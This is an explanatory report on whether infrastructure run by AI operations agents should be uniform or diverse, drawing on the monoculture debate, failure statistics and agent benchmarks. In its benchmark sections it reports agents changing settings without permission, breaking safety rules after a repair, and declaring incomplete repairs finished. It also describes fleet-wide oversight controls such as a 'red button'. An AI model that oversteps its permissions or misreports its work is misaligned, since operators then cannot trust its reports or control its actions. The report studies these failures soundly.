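# Uniformity and diversity as sources of safety in infrastructure run by AI agents

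## What it means for infrastructure run by AI agents to be uniform or diverse

Online services run on servers, networks, databases and the software that connects them, which engineers together call infrastructure. AI agents now do part of the work of running it. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or changing settings, to complete a task. This infrastructure is uniform to the extent that its machines, software and agents are copies of one another, and diverse to the extent that they differ. An engineer who understands one copy understands them all and can test or repair them together, but a fault in one copy is also present in the rest.

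The debate over uniformity and diversity is older than AI agents. In *The Evolution of Security*, the security researcher Daniel Geer (2007) asked whether having all computers alike helps or hurts security. He reasoned that automation might manage every computer, risks included, if they are alike, but that no single "pathogen" can get them all if they are all different. Two terms from that debate recur in discussions of AI agents. A fleet is a large set of machines, services or agents that someone operates together. A monoculture is a population in which most members run the same software, configuration or model and so share its faults.

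### What the agents do in late 2026

Operating infrastructure means releasing new code, watching for alerts, working out what has gone wrong when one fires, and responding, for example by restarting a program, moving traffic elsewhere, changing a setting, or undoing a recent release. Engineers take turns being on call for this, including at night and on weekends. AI agents now take part in all of this work, though their authority varies widely.

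At Google, an agent named AI Operator is the first responder to alerts from live systems. According to Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues in *AI in SRE*, the agent runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how human experts handled similar incidents. It chooses a probable cause and a remedy, waits for a set period and checks whether the alert has cleared. If it has not, the agent investigates again, and if it cannot find the cause, it hands the case and its notes to a person. A human engineer must first accept the remedy for critical operations, while the agent handles minor incidents alone. It has run on thousands of incidents, but *AI in SRE* does not give the share that it resolved without help.

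Amazon's Kiro team, which runs the servers behind a coding assistant, gives its agent less freedom. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when responses from an AI model were stalling midway. Thirteen minutes and 35 seconds later, the agent had posted a diagnosis that ruled out the rival explanations and recommended a next step. The engineer on call read it and decided what to do. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data.

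Microsoft's figures are larger and harder to interpret. The company reported in March 2026 that more than 1,300 agents working on its own services had mitigated more than 35,000 incidents. In April it described the same number of incidents as "handled autonomously". FORSMILE's *Microsoftの運用AI「Azure SRE Agent」* (2026) points out that Microsoft did not define the phrase, which could cover anything from a finished repair to an investigation that ended in a suggestion.

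Published research shows less autonomy than the company accounts do. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 systems based on language models and sorted them by what they did in evaluation rather than what their designers hoped for. Fourteen gave advice that a human carried out, six investigated with read-only access, and two had authority to change the systems they operated, both within tight limits. Neither had evidence from a controlled comparison in live operation. Most businesses still require a person to review critical decisions before an agent acts, according to *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026).

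The suppliers want to relax that requirement. In December 2026 Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, introduced a service that uses mathematical proof to check that an agent will stay inside rules its owner has set. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, argued that customers who cannot trust agents will use them only for small tasks (Albertson, 2026, *Agents at the center*). The risk from uniformity depends a good deal on how much authority the agents have. A thousand identical agents with permission to act can all make the same bad change, whereas with read-only access they can only give the same bad advice, which a thousand people then have a chance to reject. The reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein expects trouble even from a single group of agents. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) predicts an outage too complex for the agents on call, whose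 attempted repairs make matters worse before any human joins in.

### The layers that can be alike or different

Fleets are rarely entirely uniform or entirely diverse. Their systems usually share some layers but not others, and a fault in one layer directly affects only the systems that share that layer.

Two of the layers, the base model and the harness, are part of the agents. The base model is the trained AI model that one or more agents run on, and agents with the same base model inherit its weaknesses (even different models make some of the same mistakes). The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. A mistake in a shared instruction file misleads every agent that reads it, whatever model each one uses. Corrections can spread through the harness too. Somarouthu explains that the Kiro system stores each correction from an engineer once and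 then loads it into every future session. The pipeline that collects these corrections once accepted any pending text, and a bad lesson accepted that way would also reach every future session.

The software platform is the layer beneath the agents, and consists of the operating systems, databases and cloud services they look after. Configuration is a separate layer, made up of the settings and installed components that determine how software behaves on a given machine. Two servers with the same database can behave quite differently if their memory limits differ. Machines that were meant to be alike also become different through small unplanned changes, which engineers call configuration drift. Configurations can also end up alike without anyone planning it. Geer observed that administrators faced with 500 settings tend to leave more than 90% of them at their factory defaults, so that unconnected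 organisations end up with nearly the same configuration.

Interfaces and standards form a fifth layer. Google and the Kiro team both connect their agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open specification for how AI models call other software. Their fleets are therefore alike at this layer, though each runs its own programs behind the interface. A flaw in the specification would affect both companies, while a bug in one company's program would affect only that company.

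The last layer is the timing of changes. An operator can update every machine at once or use a staged rollout, which releases the update to a small part of the fleet first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Both methods leave every machine identical, but a staged rollout makes the fleet briefly diverse, so when a bad update first causes damage, most machines still run the old version. Timing can also cause harm among agents that have little in common. Joe Vaccaro, a vice president at Cisco, describes a hypothetical case in SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026). When a database slows down, one agent doubles its capacity, a second sees what looks like waste and starts merging database instances, and a third sends more traffic through them. Each action is sensible given what that agent can observe, but together they bring the database down within two minutes.

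Real systems can be uniform in some layers and diverse in others. The Kiro agents all run in one harness with one library of 107 written playbooks, but they use different models. The lead investigator uses the strongest model available, and cheaper models do the routine searching. When a judgement is unclear, the system puts the question to models from three providers at once and collects more evidence if they disagree. This check has a fair chance of revealing a weakness peculiar to one provider's model, but not an error in a playbook, since all three models may be working from the same wrong text.

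Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, the product behind the figures above, also combines one harness with more than one model, but it uses the models in different regions. According to a practitioner's account, *Getting started with Azure SRE agent and some success stories* (msandbu, 2026), it uses Anthropic's models outside the European Union and OpenAI's inside it. This division could limit how far a fault in either company's models spreads. But each agent still relies on one provider, so no incident gets a second opinion from the other company's models.

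Google's arrangement is closer to the reverse of Kiro's. According to Malesevic and Heiser's *AI in SRE*, Google uses many agents for different jobs, including following playbooks, detecting anomalies and drafting post-incident reports, and they all run on one family of models, Gemini. Google also requires that an agent that writes code be isolated from the agent that tests or reviews it, so that the first does not pass its biases to the second. This rule makes the harnesses independent but does not by itself require different base models, so two isolated agents could still make the same mistake because they learned it in the same training.

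Google also deliberately makes its agents uniform in how they change live systems. They cannot do so directly. They send each request to a common control program that does a trial run of the action, checks it against safety rules and can require human approval. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a "red button" in this program that engineers can use to pause every agent action in progress across the fleet. The button can work on all the agents only because they all use the same program, which also means that a defect in the program would affect them all.

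### Independent, correlated and common-mode failure

Engineers distinguish a fault from a failure. In the definitions Zhao and colleagues use, a fault is a condition that can cause incorrect behaviour, an error is the incorrect internal state that results, and a failure occurs when the delivered service departs from its specification. A fault can sit in thousands of machines for months without causing a failure, until some input or load triggers it.

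Failures are independent when the failure of one component doesn't change the chance that another fails. The chance that A and B both fail is then the product of their separate chances, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). If each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.01%, and this reduction is the reason for keeping a backup. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. In the extreme case, B fails whenever A does, so the chance that both fail is 1%, a hundred times the independent figure, and the backup provides no protection.

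A common-mode failure occurs when one shared cause makes several components fail. In Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026, for example, over 80% of the servers in a key network gateway stopped when heavier traffic and reduced capacity combined with a hidden defect that had been running worldwide for more than three months (Spiker, 2026, *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*).

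A shared defect is the most obvious source of correlated failures, but connections between services are another. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a payment service that slows down because a new release fills its memory. The checkout service keeps retrying its unanswered calls, and the extra traffic slows everything further. This can happen even if the two services share no code. Replacing shared components with different ones therefore removes some of the correlation between failures, but not the part caused by connections between components.

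### A thousand services

Suppose an operator runs a thousand services, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, an average of ten services fail each year, and in about 96% of years the number is from four to sixteen. A year with no failures happens about once in 23,000 years. The chance that a hundred or more services fail in the same year is about one in 10⁶⁴.

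Suppose instead that all thousand services share one fatal fault, with a 1% chance each year that something triggers it. Each service is as likely to fail as before, and the average is still ten failures a year. But on average, all thousand services fail together in one year out of a hundred, and none fail in the other 99.

Uniformity should bring some benefit, because the operator has only one design to test and repair. Suppose this cuts the chance of the fatal event tenfold, to 0.1% a year. The uniform fleet then averages one failure a year, a tenth of the independent fleet's average, but it still has a 0.1% chance each year of losing all thousand at once.

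| Fleet of 1,000 services | Average failures per year | Chance of a year without failures | Chance of losing all 1,000 in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, 1% each | 10 | about 1 in 23,000 | practically zero |
| One shared fatal fault, 1% | 10 | 99% | 1% |
| One shared fatal fault, 0.1% | 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Most real fleets lie between these extremes. If a fleet has n services, each with probability p of failing in a given year, the average number of failures per year is np. This average does not depend on ρ, the correlation between the failures of any two services, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The variance, which measures how widely the yearly number scatters around the average, does depend on ρ and equals np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. In a large fleet, even a small correlation has a large effect. With a thousand services and an average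 of ten failures a year, raising ρ from 0 to 0.01 increases the standard deviation from about three failures to more than ten.

The agents can also be a shared cause of failure. Suppose one type of agent runs all thousand of the independent services, and each year there is a 0.1% chance that it issues the same destructive command to all of them. The average number of services lost per year rises only from ten to about eleven, but the chance of losing all of them rises from practically zero to 0.1%, the same as for the improved uniform fleet. Variety among the services doesn't protect against this, because the fault is in a layer that they all share and that can change each of them.

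### Average loss and worst-case loss

Which of these fleets is safest depends on how much damage a simultaneous failure does. Suppose one service failing alone does one unit of damage, and all thousand failing at once do K times as much as a thousand separate failures. The independent fleet then suffers ten units of damage a year on average, and the improved uniform fleet suffers 0.001 × 1,000 × K = K units. The uniform fleet therefore suffers less damage on average only when K is below ten. More generally, uniformity reduces average damage only if it cuts the chance of failure by a factor larger than K.

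For some services K is close to one. If each service prepares a weekly report for a different office, a thousand late reports in one week do about as much harm as a thousand late reports over a century. K is large when the services stand in for one another, when repair staff are few, or when the repair tools depend on what has broken. The Kiro agent, for example, runs on a command-line program that sends its requests over the same serving path the agent monitors, so a total failure of that path could disable the agent along with the service.

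Separate failures are worse than simultaneous ones when a task needs every service to work. If it needs all thousand services to work all year, the independent fleet fails almost every year, while the fleet with one shared fault at 1% fails about one year in a hundred. Uniformity concentrates failures in time, which helps with such tasks but is harmful when services are meant to back each other up.

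An operator may also refuse to go by averages. A hospital network or payment system might not recover from a total loss, so its operator may find a 0.1% chance of one unacceptable, however few failures the system has in ordinary years. Geer describes this as a choice between a likely loss that the operator can tolerate and an unlikely one that it cannot, and compares it to hardening steel. Tough steel dents but does not fracture, and hardening it prevents the dents but makes it brittle enough to break.

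The risk of the brittle option is also harder to estimate from experience. An operator whose fleet suffers ten separate failures a year can soon estimate the failure rate well. But a uniform fleet with a 1% yearly chance of total loss has about a 60% chance of running for fifty years without incident, and one with a 0.1% yearly chance has about a 95% chance. Decades without an incident are therefore only weak evidence that a fleet has the lower risk. The case for uniformity in this example depends on that tenfold improvement, so it needs other evidence, such as testing.

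People take one of three positions on whether infrastructure run by AI agents should be uniform or diverse. Advocates of uniformity would make systems as alike as possible, so that operators can predict, test and patch them all at once. Advocates of diversity would keep systems different enough that no single fault or attack can bring them all down. Others would combine the two, standardising the layers where sameness makes control easier and deliberately varying the rest, including when each machine receives a change.

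## The case for uniform systems

Much of the case for uniform systems comes from a dispute about Microsoft. In 2003 Geer and several colleagues, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, argued in a paper that Microsoft's hold on the operating-system market endangered the internet, because one flaw in Windows could expose a large share of the world's computers. Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft replied in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), an exchange with Geer in a security magazine.

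Aucsmith's answer was mostly about money. Companies had settled on particular hardware and software because this made computers cheaper to buy, run and maintain, and he treated security as one item in that calculation. Many companies also write their own applications, and supporting a second kind of computer would mean writing another version of each, which would add cost and complexity. He pointed out that an airline standardises its aircraft rather than flying as many types as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them.

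The airline example shows that sensible organisations often choose uniformity, but it is weaker as an argument about safety. Grounded aircraft hurt nobody, so an airline can survive the grounding of its whole fleet for a while. When the computers that run a hospital fail, people may be hurt. Aucsmith also did not claim that everything should be alike. Living things differ in their defences against disease but share much of their basic chemistry, and he saw the same pattern in computing, where antivirus programs and firewalls vary but interfaces are standard.

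By 2010 Schneier had partly accepted this view. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) he still called monocultures dangerous, but he argued that critics like himself had underestimated the drawbacks of diversity. A company that ran half its machines on Windows and half on Linux would need more expertise, though not twice as much, since some skills overlap. He thought one operating system locked down by experts was far more secure than two configured by less expert staff. He also argued that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component, so a second system gives attackers a second set of flaws to try.

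As a hypothetical example, suppose a team protecting one operating system can hold the chance of a serious break-in to 5% a year, but the same team, split between two systems, can hold it only to 20% for each. If the two risks are independent, the mixed network has a 36% chance each year of a break-in to at least one system and a 4% chance of a break-in to both. It is about seven times as likely as the uniform network to suffer some break-in, and only slightly less likely to lose everything. If the team could protect two systems as well as one, each would have a 5% risk, and the chance of losing both would be only 0.25%.

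Both men's arguments depend on skilled staff being scarce and expensive, and AI agents could change that. An agent that maintains Linux and Windows equally well removes much of the extra cost of running both. The old argument applies to agents only if they, like people, do better with systems they know well.

### Why identical machines are easier to run

Identical machines are easier to automate, as Geer conceded in *The Evolution of Security*, partly because there are fewer states to understand. A server with ten two-option settings can be in any of 1,024 states. An operator who sets all ten the same way on every server has only one state to learn, document and test, and an agent that has diagnosed a fault on one server can apply the diagnosis to the others.

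Keeping machines in one state takes work. Operators usually write the intended settings in files, which software then applies to the machines. Engineers call this infrastructure as code. *RIVA* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for detecting configuration drift, lists several ways machines come to differ from their files. A bug or an inconsistent cloud interface can create a machine with the wrong settings and report no error. Later, manual fixes and automatic scaling can change settings directly. Engineers often have good reasons for such changes. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) draws on interviews in which staff at a large cloud provider described emergency repairs and performance tuning that nobody copied back into the files. *Demo* (2026), a short paper on a drift-detection tool, cites industry data in which two-thirds of organisations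 experience measurable drift every week. An agent that repairs live servers would add to the drift unless it also updated the files.

Uniformity can also speed up patching. In the 2000s, the US Air Force set standard configurations for two Windows operating systems and used its buying power to make suppliers install them on new computers. Nextgov's *Air Force desktop initiative named top cybersecurity success story* (2007) describes a report in which five security experts credited the policy with cutting the time to patch the network from 57 days to less than 72 hours. Lieutenant General Michael Peterson, the Air Force's chief information officer, put the new time at a day and a half, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

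But Peterson described two changes at once. The Air Force had standardised its workstations, and it had also started patching them remotely instead of having technicians patch each one by hand. Remote tools can patch a varied fleet too, so uniformity accounts for only part of the improvement. It lets engineers prepare and test one patch for every machine, which at the Air Force meant about 500,000 desktops, the number that Air Combat Command gave for one update of the standard configuration.

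Slow patching remains a serious weakness. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Exploiting vulnerabilities has become the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31% of breaches.

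Unexpected changes are easier to spot on identical machines. If every server should hold the same files, software can compare each one with an approved copy, and any difference is worth investigating even if it matches no known attack. On a varied fleet, most differences are harmless, and the operator has to work out which ones are not.

This works less well for behaviour than for files. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, a 2014 survey, describes a study by Barman and colleagues of companies that put the same intrusion detector on every machine. The detectors performed very poorly, probably because people use identical computers in different ways. An alarm threshold that suits one person's habits causes false alarms or missed attacks on another's machine. Servers that all do the same job probably behave more alike, so the problem should be smaller for them.

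Finally, a repair that works on one copy of a program should work on the others. *Automatic Software Repair* (2018), another survey, describes work by Locasto and colleagues that linked copies into an "application community" to find repairs automatically and distribute them to every copy. *Software that Learns from its Own Failures* (2015) gives the hypothetical example of word processors of the same version sending reports to a server, which detects that 17 failures have something in common. Pooling reports makes rare faults visible, since a fault that each user meets once in ten years will appear about twice a week among a thousand users. Amazon's Kiro system pools engineers' corrections to its agents in much the same way.

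Identical machines can make repair unnecessary. Geer noted that large data centres throw away Linux machines that look faulty, because repairing them is not worth the staff's time. They can do this because an identical machine is ready to take over.

### How much failure comes from wrong settings

If wrong settings cause a large share of failures, applying one good set of settings everywhere might prevent many of them. Several organisations publish relevant figures, though they count different things. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* sorts the company's outages from 2010 to 2017 by trigger. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports an Uptime Institute survey in which data-centre operators could name up to three common causes of their major outages. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2022 study by Ghosh and colleagues of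 high-severity incidents at a large cloud service. For security, Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* records how intruders first got in, and Verizon counts breaches that resulted from mistakes.

| What the source counted | Share from configuration or mistakes | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Outage triggers at Google, 2010–2017 (Google) | 31% new configuration | 37% new program version |
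| High-severity cloud incidents (Ghosh and colleagues, in Tian and colleagues) | 12.5% configuration bugs | 27.0% code bugs |
| Major network outages (Donnellan and colleagues) | 41% configuration or change management | 29% software or firmware errors |
| Major system outages (Donnellan and colleagues) | 51% configuration or change management | 53% software or firmware faults |
| Intrusions, second half of 2025 (Google Cloud) | 21% misconfiguration | 29.4% in the first half |
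| Data breaches, 2026 edition (Verizon) | 8% errors of all kinds | 12% in the 2025 edition |

The two survey rows come from small samples, 122 respondents for networks and 74 for systems, and the percentages add up to more than 100 because each person could choose several causes. Even so, configuration is clearly a major source of outages. It looks less important for breaches, where its share has been falling.

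Uniformity prevents the mistakes that arise when machines drift apart or when staff set up each one by hand. The published figures don't separate these mistakes from others, so they don't measure how much uniformity would help. If an operator sends one bad configuration to every server, the whole fleet fails even though it is uniform. Google's 31% consists of configuration changes that engineers sent out to live systems, and a more uniform fleet could have made some of those outages larger.

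A better argument is that uniformity would help organisations correct some mistakes sooner. Verizon found that organisations took almost eight months to correct half of the weak passwords and permission misconfigurations in third parties' cloud accounts. Software could find many of the wrong permissions automatically by comparing each account with a single approved configuration.

### What testing can establish

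Uniformity also lets an operator concentrate its testing on one configuration. Suppose that configuration fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p after n clean trials, because with any higher p, such a run would happen less than one time in twenty. The bound is p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

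An operator that runs 3,000 trials of a single configuration without a failure can bound that configuration's failure rate at 0.1%. If the operator divides the same trials evenly among 30 configurations, each gets 100, and even with no failures the bound for each is 3%. Bringing all 30 down to 0.1% would take 90,000 trials.

These numbers overstate the advantage. If the 30 configurations run on equal numbers of machines, 3,000 trials without a failure still bound their average failure rate at about 0.1%, the same as for the uniform fleet, because the chance of seeing no failures depends almost entirely on the average. But the operator can't tell whether one configuration is much worse than the others. A configuration that fails 2.9% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 of its trials, and it would then keep failing on a thirtieth of the fleet. This matters most when a particular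 machine has an essential job. The 3% bound also assumes that testing one configuration gives no information about the others. Thirty configurations that differ only in their memory limits share nearly all their code, so testing one partly tests the rest.

A more serious problem is that a uniform fleet's trials may not be independent. If three thousand identical servers run smoothly through the same day of light traffic, that is roughly one test of those conditions. It reveals little about a defect that only heavy traffic or a certain date would trigger. A hidden defect of this kind caused Microsoft's outage of November 2026. A uniform fleet therefore needs especially varied tests. Testing can support the tenfold improvement assumed in the example of a thousand services only if the trials vary the load, the inputs and the timing.

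The testing argument applies to the agents as well as the servers, because an agent's results in one environment may not carry over to another. *ISO-Bench* (2026) measured how well coding agents could speed up vLLM and SGLang, two programs that serve AI models to users. The best agent on one was among the worst on the other. Each agent used its preferred approach on both programs, and the approach that succeeded on one failed on the other. An operator that runs both programs would have to test its agents on each.

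### Agents in familiar and unfamiliar surroundings

The clearest evidence that agents depend on familiarity comes from tests in programming languages that almost nobody uses. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents 80 short problems, such as sorting numbers, in each of four of these languages. Earlier tests had shown that models could solve nearly all of the problems in Python or JavaScript. The agents could edit files, run their programs as often as they liked and submit up to three answers to each problem. All six scored between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from familiar Python projects, but their averages in the unfamiliar languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%.

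The strongest agents did well largely by writing Python programs that generated code in the unfamiliar language, instead of writing that code directly. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this in Brainfuck, a language whose commands are a few symbols, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27. A library of Python helper code taken from the strong agents' work raised the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 to 64, whereas written advice left it at 12. Stronger models have since replaced all of these. The top score suggests that capable agents can handle a strange system if they can reach it through a familiar one. That would favour standard tools and interfaces more than identical systems beneath them.

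Small differences in tools can have large effects too. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks and the possible actions fixed and changed only how the agent had to request an action. One version might offer a single tool for changing an order, another might split it into several, and a third might require the agent to open a transaction, enter each detail and then commit it. The study tested 11 models on up to 32 versions, with 2,748 tasks. Success ranged from zero to 97%, depending on the version. Combining all the tools in a domain into one lowered success by a median of 19 percentage points, while splitting tools usually did little harm. Even for the two closed commercial models, success varied by 32 points.

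Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on several versions also coped with new combinations of the changes it had seen, but not with new kinds of change. An operator with one tool interface could therefore train and test its agents on that interface and expect the results to hold. It would have to choose the interface carefully, though, because no version was best for every model. An interface that suits the current base model may suit its replacement badly, and in a uniform fleet every agent would then get worse at once when the operator switched models.

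Other studies support uniformity on a smaller scale. Small models often invent plausible tool names based on conventions from their training. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports that renaming the tools to match those conventions improved results by up to 17% and removed 80% of the errors caused by mismatched names. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes agents that kept calling an old tool after a new one had replaced it. Agents in a fleet that is halfway through changing its tools could make the same mistake.

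Evidence from real software is harder to interpret. *FormulaCode* (2026) compares agents with human experts at making programs run faster, and the agents fell further behind on little-known projects, possibly because those projects were less familiar. But the agents also did worse on the most popular projects than on moderately popular ones, perhaps because experts had already found the easy improvements there. The results of *LoLBench* (2026) are even harder to explain by familiarity. Averaged over 28 agents, the pass rate on tests of newly written features was 48.5% in C and C++, 46.3% in Rust and 31.7% in Python, but 13.5% in Go and only 6.0% in Java. Java is one of the most widely used languages, so the models' training data must have included a great deal of it. The Java tasks may have been harder.

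Models may also do better on familiar tasks partly because they have seen the answers, and memorised answers to public problems are of little use on a company's private servers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of 20 models in which some scored as much as 16 points higher on public tasks than on closely matched private ones.

Models seem less familiar with infrastructure than with general programming. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark with hundreds of tasks in Terraform, a common language for infrastructure as code. Models did much worse on these tasks than on standard Python tests, and many of their answers were valid Terraform that would have built the wrong infrastructure. Agents may also be more sensitive than people to local conditions. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) examines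 how long public software projects took to accept or reject proposed changes. The variation between projects was 1.76 times as large for agents' proposals as for humans' in the same projects.

Together, these experiments make a good case for giving agents familiar environments. Familiarity and uniformity are different properties, however. A company could run a thousand identical copies of an obscure system that it wrote itself, and its agents might manage all of them badly. Three popular databases, on the other hand, could be equally familiar to the agents running them. If operators everywhere follow the evidence and choose the products most familiar to the models, they will also end up with the same few products, which creates a monoculture much larger than any single fleet.

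### Agents on operations tasks

Agents still make many mistakes when they repair live systems. The most detailed recent test, *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), used 20 tasks built around an online shop, a business-management system and a workplace chat service. Each task ran an application under steady traffic and introduced one or more faults, which an agent had an hour to repair. The agent passed if the service recovered under continuing traffic, the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent left protected data and settings alone. Across 3,000 trials of ten combinations of model and harness, the best combination passed 64.3% of the time.

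Agents often failed even after finding the right repair. They made every change in the reference solution in 55% of attempts, but only 59% of those attempts passed. In about half of the rest, the agent stopped before the service had recovered. In nearly all the others, it broke a safety rule, often by changing something else after the repair was in place. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8%, while more than doubling the cost.

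The failures also differed from model to model. OpenAI's two GPT-6 models often ran out of time, while Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.7 and several others more often changed settings without permission. Fu and colleagues concluded that no single fix would help all ten models. This favours an operator with one kind of agent, who can learn its weakness and build a safeguard for it. An operator with ten kinds needs several safeguards, although agents that fail in different ways might catch one another's mistakes.

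Agents do worse when problems overlap. In the SRE-Marathon benchmark, Tian and colleagues introduced about sixty faults over an hour, so that around six were usually active at once, and ran the agent every two minutes to check the alerts. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often located a fault but rarely finished repairing it while it was still active. Depending on the application, between 39% and 76% of alerts matched more than one active fault. On SREGym, an earlier benchmark that presents incidents one at a time, the best agents diagnosed 72.6% of problems and repaired 78.5%.

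*SREGym* (2026) indirectly supports uniformity. Repairs succeeded 68% to 89% of the time, depending on the agent, when the agent's diagnosis was right, and 25 to 46 percentage points less often when it was wrong. Easier diagnosis should therefore make repairs more reliable, and a fleet with a single design should be easier to diagnose because there are fewer explanations to consider.

But there is little direct evidence on uniform fleets. None of these three benchmarks compared how the same agents perform on a uniform fleet and a varied one with the same faults. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to build from the existing benchmarks, but it would have to measure the damage from simultaneous failures as well as the average rate of repair.

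### Predictable failure

The main objection to uniformity is that predictable behaviour includes predictable failure. Geer argues in *The Evolution of Security* that identical machines need flawless protection or they "all die together". Whatever makes a uniform fleet easy to test also helps an attacker. Someone who obtains one copy can try 3,000 attacks on it in private, and an attack that works there will probably work on the whole fleet.

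Geer had also disputed that uniformity is cheap. In *Monoculture* he compared it to single-crop farming, which needs ever more fertiliser and pesticide. He said the hidden cost in computing was the labour of system administrators. Aucsmith counted the money companies save by standardising but not the growing effort of defending their standard systems.

Identical agents could make the same mistake across a whole fleet. In the multi-fault tasks of Incident-Arena, agents made only part of the necessary repair in 595 attempts and declared the job complete in 549 of them. If one agent with this tendency maintained every machine in a fleet, it could leave the same repair unfinished on all of them while reporting success to the operator each time.

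Advocates reply that people can prepare for a failure they can predict. Once engineers know that their agent stops too early, they can have the harness test every repair under load before it closes the case, and this one change corrects the problem across the fleet. Schneier took a similar view of attacks. He preferred to rely on one system and spend heavily on guarding it. He also doubted that a company could buy enough variety to make a difference, since two kinds of system are little better than one. Scott Charney, then Microsoft's chief security strategist, went further in a debate with Geer described in *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004). He said that operating systems would have to diversify "not into two but into millions", and objected to forcing such variety on a market that had not chosen it.

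Schneier supported his reply with the example of the Storm worm, which reached at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims. He explained that computers with the same operating system still had different firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and patches. This is good evidence that a monoculture in one layer need not be disastrous, but it gives little support for making every layer alike, because a thoroughly standardised fleet would lack the differences that protected most of those computers.

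Preparation also requires some warning. If a fault appears on a few machines first, uniformity is a great help, because engineers can study those machines and send the same fix to all the others. They can't protect the rest of the fleet this way if the fault stops every machine at once.

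## The case for diverse systems and the evidence from biology

The case for diversity begins with failures that give no warning. Its best-known statement is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), the paper about Microsoft that prompted Aucsmith's reply. The paper argues that computer systems need both redundancy and diversification to survive failures. Redundancy means keeping spare copies that can take over when a machine breaks down, and diversification means using more than one kind of machine. Spare copies are a cheap and proven defence against random faults, because a broken disk in one server doesn't break the disks in the others. But they do little against an attack that can reach every copy, because each spare has the same flaw as the machine it replaces.

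Suppose a service works as long as one of its servers does. In a given month, each server has a 10% chance of breaking down on its own, and there is a 1% chance of an attack that disables every server of one kind. With a single server, the service has about an 11% chance of failing. A second identical server cuts this to about 2%, and four identical servers cut it to just over 1%. More copies can't bring it below 1%, because the attack disables them all. If the four servers are two pairs of different kinds, and the attacks on each kind are independent, the chance of losing all four is only 0.04%. But the chance that an attack disables at least one pair rises from 1% to about 2%.

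Geer and colleagues thought two sorts of attack could threaten a whole society. The first strikes a unique and essential target, such as the computers that handle emergency calls. Governments can identify these targets in advance and spend heavily on guarding them. The second cascades, with each captured machine attacking others. Cascades worried them more, because the risk was highest among ordinary users with little knowledge of security. A cascade also spreads most easily when the next machine is easy to predict, and in 2002 Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States.

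They also explained why patches had not solved the problem. Microsoft was issuing one about every six days in 2003, but many home users didn't understand them and tended not to install them. Operators of critical systems also tended not to, because they couldn't risk a patch that broke something. When the Slammer worm struck that year, the patch for the flaw it used was already six months old.

The paper mixes this argument about sameness with one about quality. Geer and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's operating systems contained four to six times as much code as their competitors. They assumed that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, and concluded that Windows should have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. That assumption is a rule of thumb, and nobody had counted the flaws. Even if the estimate were right, it would support replacing Windows with one better system as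 much as using several. The paper's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had warned against software monopolies during the American antitrust case against Microsoft, though it said the seven authors had reached their conclusions independently.

### The 50% cap

Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system be allowed on more than half of the installed computers in a critical industry or in a government. They also wanted to require open standards, so that different systems could work together, and they wanted Microsoft to offer its Office programs on Linux and Mac computers too. Their proposal therefore combined diversity among operating systems with uniformity in the interfaces between them.

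They wrote that the cap would make the risk of monoculture moot, which is too strong. One attack could still disable half of an industry's computers, and the paper contains no calculation to justify that limit. Schneier later came to think that two systems are little better than one. But for limiting the damage from a single flaw, the second system makes the largest difference. With equal shares, two systems limit the loss to 50%, four to 25% and ten to 10%, so each extra system reduces the loss by less than the one before it.

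The cap also does not specify how an industry should divide its computers between systems. Suppose a hundred hospitals run two operating systems on equal numbers of computers. If fifty hospitals use only one system and fifty use only the other, an attack on one system would close fifty hospitals. If every hospital instead runs each system on half its computers, the same attack would disable half the computers in every hospital. All hundred would stay open if a hospital can treat patients with half its computers, but all would close if it needs 70% of them.

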